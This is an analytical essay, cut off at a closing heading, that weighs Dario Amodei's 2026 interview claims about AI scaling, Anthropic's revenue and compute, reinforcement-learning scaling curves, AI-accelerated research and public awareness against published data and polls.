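The phrase is still inaccurate. If the exponential continues after AI matches human experts, nobody was near the end of it in February 2026. In the same interview, Amodei said both that the end of the curve was near and that growth along it would continue. Taken literally, these statements contradict each other. He was being more careful when he made the second, so the first is the one that shouldn't be taken literally.

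The most likely explanation is that by "the end" Amodei meant the end of the part of the curve that people can measure against themselves. Just before using the phrase, he had compared the models to students and professionals at successive levels, and there is no human level above the best experts. This is a guess about what he was thinking, but it would explain why the phrase came naturally at that moment and why it confused people who had not just heard the comparison.

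In the earlier example of ten doublings, suppose human experts are at 1,024. In year nine, it would be natural to say the climb was nearly over, even though the same process would reach 2,048 in year eleven.

Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei described the country of geniuses as a beginning, calling its arrival "the starting gun" for the slower work of discovering cures, testing them and getting them to patients. A more exact version of his remark would be that AI is close to the point on the exponential where it matches the best human experts. Listeners could check that claim by seeing whether a country of geniuses has arrived by the dates he gave, whereas nobody can test whether an endless curve is near its end.

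## Which growth does Amodei expect to level off?

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue could not keep multiplying by ten, that spending on compute would be limited by the size of the economy, and that extra intelligence would eventually be worth less. These remarks are the best support for the slowdown reading. Someone who heard them but missed the later passage on China, where he said the exponential would continue, could fairly conclude that he expected the whole boom to level off.

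Most of the limits Amodei described come from outside the models, from how much money the world has and how quickly companies change their habits. But AI companies use compute to improve their models, so if spending on compute levels off, the models' abilities may rise more slowly too. Amodei only partly addressed that problem.

### Revenue

Anthropic's revenue went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. Amodei called this tenfold growth "bizarre" and said that the curve obviously "can't go on forever", because GDP is only so large. After three more years at that rate, revenue would reach $10 trillion a year, about a third of US GDP. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026 but stay very fast.

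Anthropic's revenue growth sped up at first. In early May, Amodei told a developer conference that Anthropic had tried to plan for tenfold growth a year, "and yet we saw 80x", as VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a $30 billion revenue run rate* reports. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains that 80-fold was the first quarter's growth "on an annualized basis", meaning the result if the same pace lasted all year. Tripling every quarter gives 81-fold growth in a year, so revenue had roughly tripled in three months. That fits the announcements collected by the software developer Willison (2026), in which Anthropic gave annualized revenue of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $30 billion by 6 April. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, is wrong, since that would have taken annualized revenue from $9 billion to $720 billion by the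 end of March.

Revenue growth then slowed. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third. Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. Over a full year, the earlier rate would multiply revenue by about 35 and the later rate by less than five. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, so use of the models grew faster than revenue.

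The monthly figures fluctuate more. According to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026), Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscriptions, so one busy month can raise the total a lot. This run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, up 14% in a month. But Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives $65 billion for the end of July, so the run rate grew by about a quarter in three months, a pace of only about 2.4-fold a year. Anthropic told investors to expect a further slowdown, possibly a sharp one.

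Amodei was therefore right that revenue growth would slow in 2026, though it slowed from a much higher rate than he had in mind. By his own yearly measure, it may not have slowed at all, since annualized revenue at the end of October was already nine times its level at the start of the year.

OpenAI's sales flattened more abruptly. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion of annualized revenue, the same as two months before and about 20% below its internal target. Its revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The Journal's anonymous sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI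 replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about the industry and even weaker evidence about the technology. OpenAI can lose sales because its customers prefer a new product from Anthropic, Google or Amazon, in which case progress at those companies helped cause the stall.

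### Why adoption takes time

Amodei described two fast exponentials, one for what the models can do and another, which follows from it, for their spread through the economy. He expected the spread to be "extremely fast, but not infinitely fast". His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. A developer at a start-up can begin using it at once, but a large food company may take many months longer because its lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool, and its executives have to justify the cost and plan the rollout to 3,000 developers.

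Patel called this sort of explanation "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do the job. He argued that if AI could really do an employee's work, companies ought to adopt it more easily than they hire people. Hiring is slow and risky, he said, yet employers pay something like $50 trillion a year in wages. A model could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer that had tested one copy could take on as many more as it liked.

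Amodei agreed that the models were not yet at that level, but insisted that the delays were also real. A shortage of computing power can also limit sales, even when customers' legal reviews are quick. Amodei told Patel that he accepted some risk of having more demand than Anthropic could serve, and this soon happened. In May he blamed the unexpected growth for the company's "difficulties with compute".

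Amodei expected obstacles to selling even a "country of geniuses." He thought it might keep revenue growing three- to tenfold a year when sales were already in the hundreds of billions, which no company has done. Some benefits would take longer for physical reasons. It took about a year and a half to get COVID vaccines to everyone, and people are still trying to eradicate polio 50 years after they had a vaccine. For robots, he suggested adding another year or two.

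### Why not buy more compute?

Amodei bought less compute than his forecast seemed to call for because he was uncertain about sales. Data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, so at the start of 2026 Anthropic had to decide how much compute to secure for 2027. It had about $10 billion of annualized revenue. If that kept growing tenfold each year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Serving those customers might mean committing to $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total.

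Amodei said that if revenue then came to even $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company. Slower or later growth would leave a larger shortfall. Revenue at the end of 2027 would be $250 billion with fivefold growth, a quarter of that year's compute bill, and $100 billion if tenfold growth came a year late. Buying too little compute loses a company some customers, but buying far too much may put it out of business.

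His larger rivals can take more risk because they have large, profitable businesses outside AI that could cover the losses from a mistake. In February, Ma reported that Amazon planned $200 billion in capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. Anthropic had announced $50 billion for data centers in the United States.

Patel thought this caution contradicted Amodei's dates. He said he would happily pay $5 trillion to run a real country of geniuses. If JPMorgan or Moderna did not want to hire them, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on improving AI. Patel thought the spending plans made sense only for someone who believed such a system was hard to build and a long way off.

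Amodei answered that nobody could supply $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027, and that buying $1 trillion a year would not help Anthropic much more than buying $300 billion. Patel replied that it would if a competitor bought $1 trillion. But Amodei mainly argued that if Anthropic had to pay for the compute in mid-2027 and the geniuses didn't arrive until mid-2028, it would go bankrupt before it could benefit.

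That answers the charge of contradiction well. A person who puts even odds on something happening within one to three years should not risk a company on it happening within one. Patel's argument is a stronger objection to Amodei's suggestion that trillions in revenue might come years after the technology. New medicines have to wait for trials and factories, but millions of tireless experts could do plenty of paid work that needs neither.

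Anthropic ended up buying too little compute, the affordable kind of mistake that Amodei had said he was willing to make. In May it rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with more than 300 megawatts of capacity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit to a $567 million loss in the third quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed the short-term compute, which cost far more than capacity under its long contracts, though $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity also contributed.

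Anthropic has since committed to much more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That averages nearly $110 billion a year, about a third more than October's annualized revenue. Anthropic needs to keep growing to meet these commitments, but it is not counting on another year of tenfold growth.

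### Compute and the size of the economy

Amodei estimated that the industry as a whole was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2026, that this figure was tripling each year, and that each gigawatt cost $10–15 billion a year. Capacity here means the electricity that data centers draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The table uses his capacity figures up to 2029 and continues the tripling after that.

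| Year | Capacity built | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 GW | $0.1–0.2 trillion |
| 2027 | 30–40 GW | $0.3–0.6 trillion |
| 2028 | 100 GW | $1–1.5 trillion |
| 2029 | 300 GW | $3–4.5 trillion |
| 2030 | 900 GW | $9–13.5 trillion |
| 2031 | 2,700 GW | $27–40 trillion |
| 2032 | 8,100 GW | $81–122 trillion |

The world's output is a little over $110 trillion a year, so if the tripling continued, the industry would be spending nearly all of it on compute by about 2032. Actual spending would be even higher, because the table leaves out data centers from earlier years that are still running. Long before 2032, compute would have to compete with food, housing and everything else people buy. Even if the industry could spend a tenth of world output on compute, an enormous share for one industry, the tripling would have to stop around 2030.

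Patel objected that the economy would grow as well. Amodei agreed, and expected AI to raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, but compute was tripling and the economy would not grow that fast. "At some point you run out of money in the economy," he said. After that, companies would spend roughly as much on training each new model as they had on the last.

Amodei was describing a market in which the "country of geniuses" already existed. His even-odds forecast runs to early 2029, when the industry would be spending a few trillion dollars. That is a huge sum, but the world could pay it if the revenue came. The limit on spending is therefore a weaker objection to his forecast than to his claim that models will keep improving at the same pace afterwards.

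### If training budgets stop growing

Amodei said that returns to compute are logarithmic, meaning that a model improves by a fixed amount each time its compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. For example, ability might rise by one step for every tenfold increase in training compute.

- If compute triples every year, ability rises by 0.48 of a step a year.
- If compute grows by 15% a year, in line with the economy Amodei expects, ability rises by 0.06 of a step, an eighth as much.
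- If compute stays the same, ability does not rise at all.

Amodei used this logic to explain why an AI company would not put 70% of its compute into training rather than 50%. The change would multiply training compute by 1.4, which adds 0.15 of a step. A company whose compute triples every year would gain that much in less than four months anyway. He thought the company might do better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

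But once budgets level off, waiting no longer brings the extra compute. Dev Patnaik argues that each further gain takes more effort, and although that argument is weak while spending multiplies, it would then be correct. Cheaper chips would still provide some extra compute for the same money, but the rest of the growth would have to come from better training methods. If methods made each unit of compute go three times as far every year, ability would rise by 0.95 of a step a year while compute was also tripling, and by half that once compute stopped growing. To keep the old pace, methods would then have to improve ninefold a year.

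Amodei said that "algorithmic improvements" would continue after budgets levelled out, but not whether they would be large enough to make up the difference. Patel came close to asking this when he said that AI companies could keep their profits only by making algorithmic progress forever. Amodei disagreed, but his reply was about competition. He expected three or four large firms to share the market, as in cloud computing, because entry costs so much.

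Amodei came closest to an answer when he talked about AI models building the next AI models. Millions of models working as expert researchers might find better methods much faster than people do, and they would arrive before the money stopped growing. If so, progress could keep its pace or even speed up. He didn't estimate how large this effect would be, so his confidence that the exponential continues beyond human level rests on an effect nobody has yet observed.

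### How fast could the economy grow?

Amodei gave no calculation for his figure of 10–20% growth a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) think that even 10% is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. They believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, so their disagreement with him is about economic growth rather than the models.

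They recommend asking how rich people will be before asking about growth rates. An economy growing by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, which would be a remarkable change from today's rate of about 2%. At 16.6%, which is within Amodei's range, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

Moll and Imas accept that standard theory allows such growth. Normally, adding more machines helps less and less, because there are only so many workers to use them. If machines can replace the workers, that limit disappears. But for this to happen soon, they argue, five things must all be true:

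- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
- Customers can afford the extra output, and firms invest enough to make it.
- AI does not cause cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself advances explosively.

The second condition is the least obvious. As automated goods become cheap, people can shift more of their spending to things that machines can't fully provide, such as personal care or land in a popular city. Growth then depends more on the parts of the economy that AI has changed least. This slows growth more than the delays Amodei described, because it continues after every company has adopted the technology.

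Their case is better argued than his, though they say the uncertainty is enormous. They have also bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They could win the bet even if Amodei is right, since growth of 12% would fall within his range. Amodei's own worry about the average was that growth might reach 50% in Silicon Valley and places connected to it while hardly changing elsewhere.

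Who is right matters surprisingly little for compute. After six years, the world economy would be 2.3 times its present size with 15% annual growth and 1.3 times with 4.5%. The larger economy would be about 1.8 times the size of the smaller one, and spending that triples every year grows by that much in about six months.

### What extra intelligence is worth

In the passage where Amodei said most clearly that models would keep getting smarter, he also wondered how much that would matter "after you've already solved human biology". He said there would be harder and more obscure mathematics problems to work on, but perhaps nothing else of importance. On this view, the models' ability could keep rising exponentially while the benefit to people levelled off.

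He already saw a small version of this in chatbots, where making the model smarter "doesn't really help the average consumer that much". Someone whose computer has frozen needs to be told to restart it, and a better model can't improve on that advice. Amodei thought the advice might be worth a dollar, or a few cents. But if a model told a pharmaceutical company which part of a molecule to move, those few words could be worth tens of millions of dollars. He concluded that chatbots were reaching their limits as a product, but that the economy still had plenty of use for smarter models.

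## Why does he expect AI ability to keep rising?

Amodei's belief that models will keep improving is older than Anthropic. In 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and he told Patel that he still holds the same view. He argued that clever new techniques matter much less than people think, and that progress depends on about seven things:

- the amount of raw compute
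- the quantity of data
- the quality and variety of the data
- how long training lasts
- an objective that can "scale to the moon", meaning one that a model can keep getting better at
- normalization and conditioning (he counted these as two), which keep the numbers inside the model stable while it trains

Pre-training and reinforcement learning each provide such an objective, and Amodei thinks either will keep improving a model as long as the developer supplies more of everything else.

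Numerical stability can matter a great deal, though it sounds like the least important item on Amodei's list. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) found that doing one step of the calculation more precisely raised the score a model was approaching from 52% to 61%. Other evidence suggests that Amodei gives cleverness too little credit. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company's new pre-training methods need less than a tenth of the compute its previous model needed to reach the same ability. Part of that gain came from better data, which is on his list, but part came from changes to the model's design and training procedure.

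The list is also so broad that few results could contradict it. If progress from pre-training slowed and reinforcement learning became the main source of gains, Amodei could say that reinforcement learning was just another objective for the blob. His more specific claims about reinforcement learning are easier to test.

### Does reinforcement learning scale like pre-training?

Patel said pre-training had well-known public trends across many orders of magnitude of compute, while reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that it was "just the same". Other companies had published charts in which a model's score on mathematics contests was log-linear in training time, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. He said Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks.

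Patel was slightly out of date, because Khatri and colleagues had proposed such a law four months earlier. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour) to train models on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. In their largest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. This supports Amodei's view that reinforcement learning is predictable. But the curve that fitted was an S-curve:

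R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the share of problems the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

The middle of this curve looks log-linear. Suppose a model starts at zero, its ceiling is 60% and B is 1. Four measurements, each with ten times the compute of the one before, could then be 5.5%, 30%, 54.5% and 59.4%. The first two tenfold increases each add 24.5 points, and the last adds about 5. A researcher who stopped after three measurements would draw a straight line and expect 79% next.

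Training runs often stop too early to show whether performance will level off. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess and used a log-linear formula because most of their runs never got near a plateau. They note that nobody can reliably identify the ceiling without a run long enough to reach it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both a log-linear formula and one with a ceiling to two runs, and the fits were almost indistinguishable. They then extended each run to nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the log-linear fit, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off.

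These ceilings can be well below 100%. With the best method Khatri and colleagues found, their smaller model was heading towards 61%, so it would have kept failing about two problems in five however long they trained it. The ceiling depended on the model and the method. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and beat the smaller model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Letting a model write longer answers also raised the ceiling. A company that keeps building larger models with better methods can therefore move to a higher S-curve before the old one flattens.

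A score with no maximum avoids the problem with percentages. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) uses Elo, the chess rating system, to score models that are not language models. The ratings rose log-linearly with compute, and the researchers could extrapolate them across a hundredfold increase in compute. Meta also found log-linear gains for its language model on the training problems, and smooth gains on problems the model had not seen.

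Amodei was right that gains from reinforcement learning look log-linear over the range that most developers have tried, but his claim that they are "just the same" as pre-training is too strong. In the two language-model tests that extended a fitted curve, the researchers only about doubled the compute, and one of the three main curves bent in a way that a straight line would have missed.

### The cost of each gain

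Even when ability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, further gains can become too expensive. In the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated how quickly scores rose with compute from charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a mathematics contest from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute. Letting the model think for 100 times as long also takes it from 20% to 80%, but the developer then pays for the extra thinking every time someone uses the model.

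Ord explains why the early gains seemed to need little extra compute. If pre-training uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, or by 9%. Once reinforcement learning also uses 100 units, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100, or 5.5 times as much. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point. He estimated that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a million times more reinforcement learning, and concluded that the period when reinforcement learning could bring progress with little extra compute was nearly over.

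He and Amodei both describe the curve as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but they disagree about whether anyone can afford to keep moving along it. Compute that triples every year takes just over two years to grow tenfold and more than eight to grow 10,000-fold. If reinforcement learning gave the same return on compute as in OpenAI's charts, it could not by itself produce a country of geniuses by early 2029.

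But the returns can improve. Shen and colleagues found that models with longer pre-training learned faster from reinforcement learning, in both mathematics and chess. As the total budget for their smallest chess model grew, the best share to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. Those models were tiny, and Ord was working from charts without numbers on the compute axis, so neither result is strong evidence about the exact returns at a company like Anthropic. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that the unusually fast recent progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute, but still gave a median of three years until AGI.

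### From narrow training to general skill

Training on contest mathematics supports Amodei's forecast only if it also makes models better at other work. He expects it to, because he saw something similar with OpenAI's early language models. The company trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of literary text, about a billion words by his recollection, and the model's gains on that text did not carry over much to other kinds. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a much wider range of text, collected from links on Reddit, and the model began to generalize. Amodei remembered giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern. Without being trained to, it was doing a crude form of linear regression, a statistical method for fitting a line to data.

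Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change. Developers started with math contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks.

Patel objected with an argument he loosely attributed to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" makes a case much like the Big Blob hypothesis, but Sutton is sceptical of language models. In Patel's paraphrase, a system that could really learn the way people do would not need billions of dollars of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser. If models do need them, companies may be scaling the wrong thing.

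Companies spend heavily on this kind of training. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, three suppliers of training data and practice environments each have more than $1 billion in annualized revenue. Amodei answered that developers use many tasks so that the model learns something it can apply elsewhere, not to teach it every skill one by one. They used many kinds of text for the same reason.

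Amodei accepted that models' need for so much data is a real puzzle, but he thought it probably doesn't matter. Someone who takes in 30,000 words a day for 30 years has met about 330 million, while developers train models on trillions. Amodei suggested that pre-training partly does for models what evolution did for people, since a human brain starts life with a great deal of structure and a model starts with random numbers. On this view, training falls somewhere between evolution and a human education, so it is unfair to compare it with education alone. That may explain why training needs so much data, but it does not show that the trained model will learn new things as well as a person does.

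Published results on generalization are mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help on every task. These results are consistent with Amodei's view, since he would expect them from narrow training, but they don't test his prediction about broad training. Meta's gains on unseen problems are more encouraging, though the company did not say how different those problems were from the training problems.

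It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning teaches a model and how much it just helps the model choose better among things it could already do. In another test, Cheng and colleagues had Qwen answer each question 16 times and counted the different approaches it used. The average number of approaches fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. Yet about 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that had not appeared in the 16 earlier attempts at the same question. Shen and colleagues saw both effects in chess. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened moves the model already favoured, and on hard ones it sometimes led the model to correct moves it had almost never tried.

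Almost all of this research uses tasks with answers that a computer can check, which are the tasks Amodei is most confident about. Patel thought Amodei's emphasis on checking showed a lack of faith in generalization, since people get good both at work that can be checked this way and at work that can't. Amodei disagreed, and said that even if he was wrong, models would master all the checkable tasks and some of the others. The published experiments provide little evidence about how likely that outcome is.

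### Learning on the job

Patel's other main objection came from trying for years to get models to do simple text tasks, such as finding the best clips in a transcript. He rated their work about seven out of ten, but said he couldn't help them improve as he could with his video editors. Models mostly lack the ability to keep learning on the job, which researchers call continual learning, because their training ends before customers start using them.

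Amodei replied that models might not need it. They start with far broader knowledge than any employee, and they can learn temporarily from their context window, the text a model can consider at one time. A window of a million tokens (words or parts of words) holds what might take a person days or weeks to read. In programming, a model can read a company's code at the start of a task and understand in minutes what a new engineer might take six months to learn. Amodei said that users of Claude Code rarely complained that it hadn't worked at their company for long enough.

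Patel pointed out that programming is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs is already written down in the code, whereas a video editor's knowledge of Patel's tastes is mostly in the editor's head. This is a good objection, and Amodei's answer about code does not really address it. Someone could write down the missing knowledge, but then a person would have to do some of the learning for the model.

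Longer context windows would help. If a million tokens hold one or two weeks of experience, six months would need 13 to 26 million. Patel noted that windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and then roughly stopped growing. He added that users found models got worse when the windows were very full. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Long windows use a lot of memory on the chips, and a model may do badly with a long window if its developer trained it on short ones. He did not respond to Patel's suggestion that the same compute would cover fewer examples if the training texts were longer.

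When Patel asked why there wouldn't be another missing ability after this one, Amodei replied that critics had said models could handle grammar but not meaning, and later that they couldn't reason. He said those barriers had tended to dissolve "within the big blob of compute". The record is impressive, but barriers that fell are easier to remember than ones that held, and Amodei said some barriers were real, including the need for data.

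He was less certain here than on most other points. He said that broad training and long context windows "may just be enough" for a country of geniuses, but that he didn't know for sure. He also saw a good chance that Anthropic or others would solve continual learning within a year or two. His forecast therefore holds if existing methods are enough or if new ones arrive in time.

### AI that speeds up AI research

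Amodei also expects AI to help build better AI. The 15–20% speed-up from coding models that he described to Patel was an early sign of this. Six months earlier the speed-up had been 5%, which he thought had been too small to matter.

Amdahl's law shows how much work AI would have to take over to produce such a speed-up. The computer designer Gene Amdahl used it to explain why adding processors speeds up only part of a program. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

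overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does its share instantly, p/s is zero. A team working 20% faster finishes in 100 hours what used to take 120, so AI has removed 20 of the 120 hours, or about 17%. For a team working 15% faster, AI has removed 15 of 115 hours, or about 13%. Amodei's estimate is therefore equivalent to fully automating about 13–17% of the work.

| Overall gain in speed | Share of work, if AI does it instantly | Share of work, if AI only doubles its speed |
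|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 15% | 13% | 26% |
| 20% | 17% | 33% |
| 40% | 29% | 57% |
| 100% (twice as fast) | 50% | 100% |
| 900% (ten times as fast) | 90% | impossible |

Amdahl's law also explains why Amodei expects the gains from automation to accelerate. Automating the first tenth of the work makes a team only 11% faster, but going from 80% to 90% doubles its pace, from five times the original speed to ten. But the work AI cannot speed up eventually takes nearly all the time. If a tenth of the work is waiting for experiments to finish, the team can never go more than ten times as fast as it did originally. Amodei mentioned the law himself when he said that Anthropic had to remove everything that prevented it from "closing the loop".

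Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they tend to do more of whatever starts taking less time. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, allowed for this in an analysis of Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. In a standard economic model, output then rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times, even if AI helps with nothing else. AI progress also depends on compute, so the same gain would make overall progress only about 1.8 times as fast.

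Kwa's calculation depends on how much the extra code is worth. If AI uses nearly twice as many lines to do the same thing, his estimate for researchers falls to around 2. He also warned that some of the code might be barely useful, and said that colleagues at METR disagreed with him. Anthropic said in April that the overall speed-up was "well short of" a doubling. These figures are compatible with Amodei's snowball, but they are too uncertain to show how fast it is growing.

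### Were programmers really faster?

Patel doubted that people could judge their own productivity, and an experiment supported him. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

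The trial measured time, though Patel described the result as a 20% fall in how much code the projects accepted. Becker and colleagues were careful about how far the result applied, because the programmers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had high standards, and fewer than half of the programmers had used the main AI tool before. The trial showed that people can believe AI is speeding them up while it slows them down, but not that AI slows programmers down in general.

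Amodei replied that within Anthropic the benefit of the tools was "really unambiguous". He said the company was under so much commercial pressure that it had "zero time for bullshit", and that it could see the results in new models every few months. He added that Anthropic would not worry about competitors using its tools if they made people less productive. None of these points measures the tools' effect. Busy people can misjudge their tools, and new models might have arrived just as quickly without them because Anthropic had more compute. The worry about competitors shows only that Anthropic's leaders believe in the tools.

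But the trial is not strong evidence against his estimate. It ended in June 2025, and Amodei thought that even a couple of months later the benefit was only about 5%. He was also describing newer tools and a company whose staff had much more practice with them.

Eleven days after the episode came out, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, which had begun in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers took part again, and this time they finished tasks in 18% less time with AI. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time. Both margins of error included zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

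The second trial makes a real speed-up more likely but cannot confirm Amodei's figure, because it measured individual programming tasks and his figure was for the whole process of building models. Epoch AI has since looked at the public code for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It found that on a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models generated those time estimates, which may be inaccurate.

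### What his commercial interest shows

Amodei gains when people expect rapid progress, so outside evidence matters most for claims based on data that only Anthropic has. Outsiders could not check his statement that reinforcement learning was working on a wide variety of tasks at Anthropic, or his estimate of the speed-up. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and concluded that the company's survey of how its staff used AI provided little information about the overall level of risk. The survey had too few respondents, among other problems, and METR's earlier research had found that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

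His commercial interest does not make his argument wrong. He held the Big Blob hypothesis about four years before he co-founded Anthropic, so he did not invent it to attract the company's investors. Competitors and university researchers, who have no reason to help Anthropic raise money, have found some of the same patterns in reinforcement learning. He also gave a modest figure for the speed-up from coding models, although a larger one would have promoted Anthropic better.

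His early bet on scale made him successful as well as rich, which could bias him even if he never thinks about investors. People who were right when most others doubted them may be slow to notice when the evidence changes. He would need to take seriously evidence like the plateaus that Khatri and colleagues found, but in the interview he described only the straight lines.

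## Has the public failed to notice how fast AI is advancing?

Amodei complained in his interview with Patel that people did not see how far AI had come. At the start he found it "absolutely wild" that they were still arguing over "the same tired, old hot-button political issues", and at the end he said the average person had no idea. He added that events look inevitable once they have happened, so historians will struggle to imagine a time when a few people were betting on AI and the world around them was "not acting on that at all". He was trying to change that by writing essays and talking to policymakers.

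The month before, he had made two remarks about why people miss how fast AI is advancing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, quotes him telling Bloomberg at Davos that an exponential seems slow until "it just zooms past you". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that every few months the public either decides that AI is "hitting a wall" or gets excited about some breakthrough, while the models' abilities have risen smoothly. The two remarks seem to be about different people. Someone with no idea what AI can do doesn't change their mind about it every few months, so the second fits investors and commentators better than the general public.

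Amodei's complaint is that people don't know what AI can do, underestimate how fast it is improving, and don't act on what they know. Polls from February and March 2026 show that Americans were more aware of AI, and more worried about its speed, than he suggested. He was right that most people had underestimated how fast AI was improving, but most experts had underestimated it too.

### What people knew in February 2026

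The Pew Research Center began a survey of 5,119 American adults four days after Patel's episode came out. In the survey, 48% said they had heard or read a lot about AI, 48% a little and 3% nothing at all (Pew Research Center, 2026). In December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, only 26% had heard a lot. Pew dropped a short definition of AI from the question in 2026, but the figure had already reached 47% in 2025, so the new wording does not explain the rise.

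Fewer people had used AI much. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that 49% used chatbots and 24% used them every day. The most common purpose was searching for information. ChatGPT was by far the most popular chatbot, used by 44% of adults, while 6% used Anthropic's Claude.

Amodei had acknowledged that a smarter chatbot does little for the average consumer. The clearest gains were in programming and advanced mathematics, which most people never do, so someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can't see much of the progress he was talking about, however closely they look. This supports his claim that the public did not know what AI could do, but it also makes their ignorance much less surprising.

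The March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults how much they felt they knew about AI. Fourteen percent said a great deal, 31% a good amount, 34% just some and 19% hardly anything. Sixty-four percent of Generation Z chose one of the top two answers, compared with 11% of people born between 1928 and 1945. These are self-ratings, so someone who feels well informed may still be a year out of date.

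The same poll found that 76% of Americans thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, about the same as in April 2025. The models had improved a great deal in between. Some people had probably missed the improvement, but others may have noticed it and had good reason to remain doubtful, because a model can solve harder problems than before and still make things up.

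"No idea" is therefore too strong, because half of the country's adults had heard a lot about AI and half used it. But having heard about AI or used a chatbot is weak evidence that someone could have described what the best models were doing in February 2026, and Amodei was probably right that most people couldn't.

### Too fast is not an estimate

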